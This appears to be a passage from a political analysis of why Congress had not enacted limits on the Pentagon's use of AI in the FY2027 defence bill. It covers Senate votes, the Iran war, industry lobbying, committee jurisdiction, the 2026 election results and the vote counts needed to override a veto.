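On 14 July Republicans tried to start debate in the full Senate and fell ten votes short. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that Democrats voted against proceeding, and that their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited Trump's military actions involving Iran and the bill's cost. Democrats therefore blocked a bill that contained AI rules written largely by Democrats, which shows that they gave those rules lower priority than their objections to the military actions and the cost.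 That was a reasonable choice if they expected to get the rules later in the year, since a war was already killing people and nobody had shown that the Pentagon was using AI in ways the rules would forbid.

Eight days later the House passed its version by four votes. Its committee had approved the bill by almost four to one in June, and the sections on AI can't explain such a large drop in support. *Mỹ*, an account of the vote in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP, describes Democrats' complaints about the cost and about paying for a war they considered illegal, and disputes over election rules backed by Trump and closer military cooperation with Israel.

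The AI sections in a House Armed Services Committee draft were unlikely to meet strong opposition. They contained a programme for reporting AI incidents, a framework for deploying models quickly and an order to update the policy on autonomous systems.

The Senate did not take up its bill again before the election. Because the full Senate had not passed a version, staff of the two committees negotiated from the Senate committee's text and the House bill.

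### What the administration objected to

AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that President Trump had bristled at anything that might hinder the industry and had encouraged companies to police themselves. In September he signed an accord with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia that did not rule out regulation but relied largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by auditors.

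But that accord dealt with the companies, while the NDAA's AI rules deal with the Pentagon. Hegseth's January strategy is better evidence of what the Pentagon would dislike, because he set up a board to waive rules, and a statute would prevent it from waiving some of them.

Yet the administration would have found it awkward to attack the Senate text's language on human judgment. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" is the Pentagon's own standard, Trump promised human accountability in his June memorandum, and in November he agreed with Xi that people should be involved in military decisions made by AI. The Pentagon's most natural objection is that Congress would stop it from changing its own rules quickly. That concern is reasonable for the details of testing, which can go out of date in weeks, but much less so for a rule that a person must decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

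Some Republicans have tired of Hegseth's treatment of Congress, which could make them more willing to bind him by law. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) read both chambers' bills as attempts to limit the Pentagon's power over policy, and noted that the Senate bill would restrict officials' travel until they met certain objectives. Todd Harrison, a budget expert at the American Enterprise Institute, told The New York Times that Hegseth had hurt his own budget request by being "combative" and refusing to engage with lawmakers on the Iran war.

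Republican leaders have also questioned the Pentagon's plans for autonomy. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that the Pentagon wanted its new Autonomous Warfare Command ready by October 2027, but that support for it in the defence bill was weak. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, was hesitant. But the dispute was about creating another headquarters, not about autonomous weapons themselves, and a member could oppose the command and still want more drones.

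### How much the companies mattered

The Gain AI Act shows that a company can get a clause removed from the NDAA. There is much less evidence that companies got the limits on military AI removed, and there are some reasons to doubt that they needed to.

The technology industry's biggest public campaign was about state AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wanted one national standard to replace them, and its chief economist estimated that this would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The campaign has not gone well. In July 2025, despite industry support for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

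Arms manufacturers had other worries. When the Senate committee published its plans in June, the Aerospace Industries Association quickly attacked the limits on share buybacks and dividends, as well as a requirement to give the military more technical data for repairs. Both could directly cost its members money. Rules on human judgment might require more testing, but the Pentagon would normally pay for it in the price of the weapon.

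AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the election. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation, raised more than $100 million, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February, two weeks before Hegseth's deadline, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Neither group campaigned mainly on autonomous weapons. But a politician who expects one of them to pay for attack advertisements may become cautious about AI in general, and voting records would not show that influence.

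Anthropic's spending deserves the same suspicion as its rivals'. If Congress forbade the military to use AI for mass domestic surveillance, Anthropic's ban on that use would no longer put it at a disadvantage against OpenAI or xAI. Because the company would benefit commercially from a law it considers right, its support is weak evidence that the law is good, though the benefit does not make the law a bad one.

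Another proposal could have affected whether suppliers could keep safeguards without a law. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators wanted to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the defence bill. Competitors that agree on which terms to refuse risk breaking antitrust law. Depending on its wording, an exemption might have let Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agree openly to hold the same limit, as their employees had called for in February. It could also have let them make agreements that benefited only themselves.

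### Committee territory and the calendar

A committee's power depends on which subjects it controls, so its chairman seldom gives any of them up willingly. This helps explain why nearly all the surveillance limits in these bills apply only to the Pentagon. If the armed services committees wrote the same rule for the FBI, the judiciary committees would expect a say, and their chairmen could refuse to agree.

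A single committee on AI might solve this, but Congress has not agreed to create one. Lau and colleagues report that Jeffries declined in October to rule out a special House panel, and that some incoming Democratic committee chairs then lobbied against it to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI, challenged Schumer for the Democratic leadership and lost on 1 December.

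The subject is also hard for members to master. In February Senator Angus King, an independent on the Armed Services Committee, warned that AI could turn the country into "a police state". He added that he feared Congress was "sort of stymied by the complexity of it" (Chalfant 2026, in *Debatable*). Democrats then added to the complexity by introducing five Senate bills with five different standards, and few senators have time to compare them.

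Congress had little time even for bills that everyone considered necessary, so a clause that needed another week of negotiation was easy to postpone. A temporary spending law, which Trump had signed on 2 September, funded the government only until 11 December. Members returned on 9 November with about a month to prevent a shutdown, finish the NDAA and deal with a long-delayed farm bill. By 30 November Congress had enacted none of the 12 spending bills it is supposed to pass each year, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*.

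But a lack of time does not stop every difficult bill. On 3 December Trump signed a law that speeds up permits for energy projects and requires new data centres to plan to pay for the extra electricity they need. AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* (2026) reports that he thanked the sponsors by name, including the Democratic senators Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse. Although the law weakened environmental reviews that many Democrats value, it passed because Trump wanted it and both parties got something from it, whereas limits on military AI included nothing Trump had asked for.

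The Iran war delayed the NDAA more than anything else did. Kaine voted no in June because of it, Schumer gave it as his first reason for blocking debate in July, and it was still the main dispute in December. On 3 December, Richman reported in The Epoch Times that Democrats including Senator Tammy Duckworth wanted to end funding for the war unless Congress authorised it. They could seek this through an amendment to either the spending bill or the NDAA.

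The war strengthened the case for AI limits but also made them harder to pass. The strike on the school in Minab gave people a strong reason to ask how the military chooses its targets. But Democrats can attach only a limited number of demands to a bill that Trump must sign, and most would rather use one to stop the war than to define human judgment.

### Support among Republicans and voters

Republicans were not united against limits. Tom Barrett helped introduce the House bill on autonomous weapons, and in November Nathaniel Moran of Texas became one of three co-chairs of a new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Roger Wicker, also a Republican, chaired the Senate committee that put AI rules into its text.

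In the Senate, though, Republican support was mostly for milder measures. In October senators from both parties introduced a bill that would have the Pentagon set reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for its large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Such a law would give the Pentagon more information about the models it buys but would not stop it from using them to profile protesters.

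Two Republicans on the Armed Services Committee told Chalfant about their doubts in February. Mike Rounds thought it was too early to say whether the military needed more limits and wanted to be sure that troops had the tools they needed. Tommy Tuberville compared AI to the early internet, which had worried people and then "turned out to be a good tool for everybody". Rounds's position leaves room for a law that requires testing, since he said he wanted better information. Tuberville's comparison is less helpful, because the internet also gave governments much of the data that worries supporters of surveillance limits.

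Polls are encouraging for supporters of AI regulation in general. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate.

Neither result shows that voters wanted human control of weapons. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast because of jobs or schoolwork may still want the Navy to have the best drones. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike for their effect on electricity bills. The permitting law partly satisfied voters who were angry about data centres, and Congress could pass it without limiting the Pentagon's use of AI. The polls suggest that senators could vote for limits with little risk of angering the public, but don't show that they would lose support by voting against them.

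### The election and the last weeks of the old Congress

On 3 November Democrats won both chambers. By 1 December they had at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 in the Senate to 44, counting independents who vote with them. The new members take office on 3 January 2027.

Who chairs the defence committees matters as much as the totals. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) names Adam Smith as the likely chair of the House Armed Services Committee and Jack Reed as the likely chair of the Senate one. Reed and Coons wrote the mild Senate bill, and Reed's committee had already preferred their approach to Gillibrand's while he was in the minority. A Democratic majority therefore makes a law more likely without making Gillibrand's ban very likely, at least if Reed's views have not changed since June.

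Republicans kept control until January. On 3 December, Senator John Thune, their leader in the Senate, took a procedural step towards a large package that would temporarily fund the government and might include the NDAA and the farm bill. Thune said the NDAA had "come together" enough to pass if paired with another bill, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). Senate Republicans were also becoming more open to a Democratic proposal to replace used munitions while blocking money for further offensives against Iran.

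Thune hoped to publish the text over the weekend of 5 December. It was still not public that Saturday, so nobody outside the talks could say which AI clauses remained. Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* reported that Hegseth asked Congress that day for Trump's full $1.5 trillion defence budget, including money for autonomy and "drone dominance", and that twelve senators were still trying to remove sections on military cooperation with Israel.

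Both versions contained a system for reporting AI incidents, so that was the AI provision most likely to survive. Both also addressed the policy on autonomous weapons, but the Senate committee wanted to write the standards into law, while the House wanted the Pentagon to update its directive. An obvious compromise would order the Pentagon to update the directive and list some things the update must include. A later secretary could probably still change whatever Congress had left off the list, so this would be a weaker limit than it sounded.

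Only the Senate committee's version included the nuclear and surveillance bans, and a clause that appears in only one version is normally easier to drop. The nuclear ban had the better chance, because Trump's own agreement with Xi had a similar aim and the military would lose almost nothing. The surveillance ban might also survive if it keeps Coons and Reed's exception for anything done in accordance with the law, because the Pentagon would then have little reason to fight it.

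If Congress did not finish the NDAA by 3 January, both versions would expire, along with all the separate AI bills, and work would start again. Some Democrats might welcome that. They already favoured short-term spending bills so that they could negotiate the rest once they had the majority. The White House was also planning for a delay and had asked for temporary funding until 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026).

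Waiting is riskier with AI limits than with spending. The new majorities will write the 2028 defence bill (the NDAA) from a budget request due in February 2027, and Congress often doesn't finish the NDAA until December. A Democrat who rejected a weak rule hoping for a stronger one could easily go another year with neither. The argument for waiting is that a weak rule lets members claim they have solved the problem and move on. It seems better to take a modest rule on human judgment now and amend it later, because the NDAA comes back every year. A surveillance ban that forbids nothing new is harder to defend, since it might persuade voters they have a protection that doesn't exist.

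### Why the new majorities are not enough

From January, Democrats will be able to pass a bill through the House without Republican votes, but they would need much broader support to overcome a Senate filibuster or a presidential veto.

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Seats held by Democrats | 259 | 56 |
| Votes to pass a bill | 218 | 51 |
| Votes to end debate | No such rule | 60 |
| Votes to override a veto | 290 | 67 |

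These figures assume that every member votes. Ending debate in the Senate would take all 56 Democrats and four Republicans. That seems possible for a rule on nuclear launch or a requirement to test weapons. It is less likely for a ban on autonomous weapons, which some Democrats from states with large arms factories might not support either.

Democrats could try to avoid the 60-vote rule by putting limits in a budget bill, which can pass the Senate with a simple majority. But the Senate excludes from these bills anything that has only an incidental effect on the budget, and a rule about who may approve a drone strike would almost certainly fail that test. A majority could also abolish the 60-vote rule. Either way, Trump would still be president until January 2029 and could veto whatever they passed.

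To override a veto, Democrats would need the votes of 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Congress overrode Trump only once in his first term, on a defence bill. He vetoed the NDAA in December 2020 because it would rename bases that honoured Confederate officers and did not repeal a law that protects social media companies from lawsuits. The House voted to override by 322 to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13.

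That episode is the best argument for continuing to use the NDAA. Many Republicans who would never have defied Trump over the names of bases alone voted to override his veto because they wanted to save the defence bill that included the renaming. A modest AI clause could benefit in the same way. But the 2021 bill had passed both chambers by large margins before the veto, whereas the House passed its 2027 bill by four votes. If the NDAA becomes a party-line bill, the opposition will have no reason to save it, and putting a controversial clause in it will no longer protect the clause.

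The majority also decides what the first draft says. In 2026 a Democrat who wanted a stricter limit had to persuade a Republican chairman to add it. In 2027 Reed or Smith can include the limit from the start, and a Republican who dislikes it will have to persuade them to remove it or find enough votes to stop the bill. If the limit survived, Trump would have to decide whether to veto the military's yearly bill over it.

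Democrats can investigate without 60 votes or Trump's signature. Smith said the day after the election that oversight of the Pentagon would be his committee's top priority. He said it would include more public testimony from senior officials and "examining contracts and other financial support awarded to private companies". As chairman he could subpoena the agreements with OpenAI, Google and the other suppliers, which Senator Warren could only request. The suppliers would then have to choose whether to obey Congress or Trump's November order.
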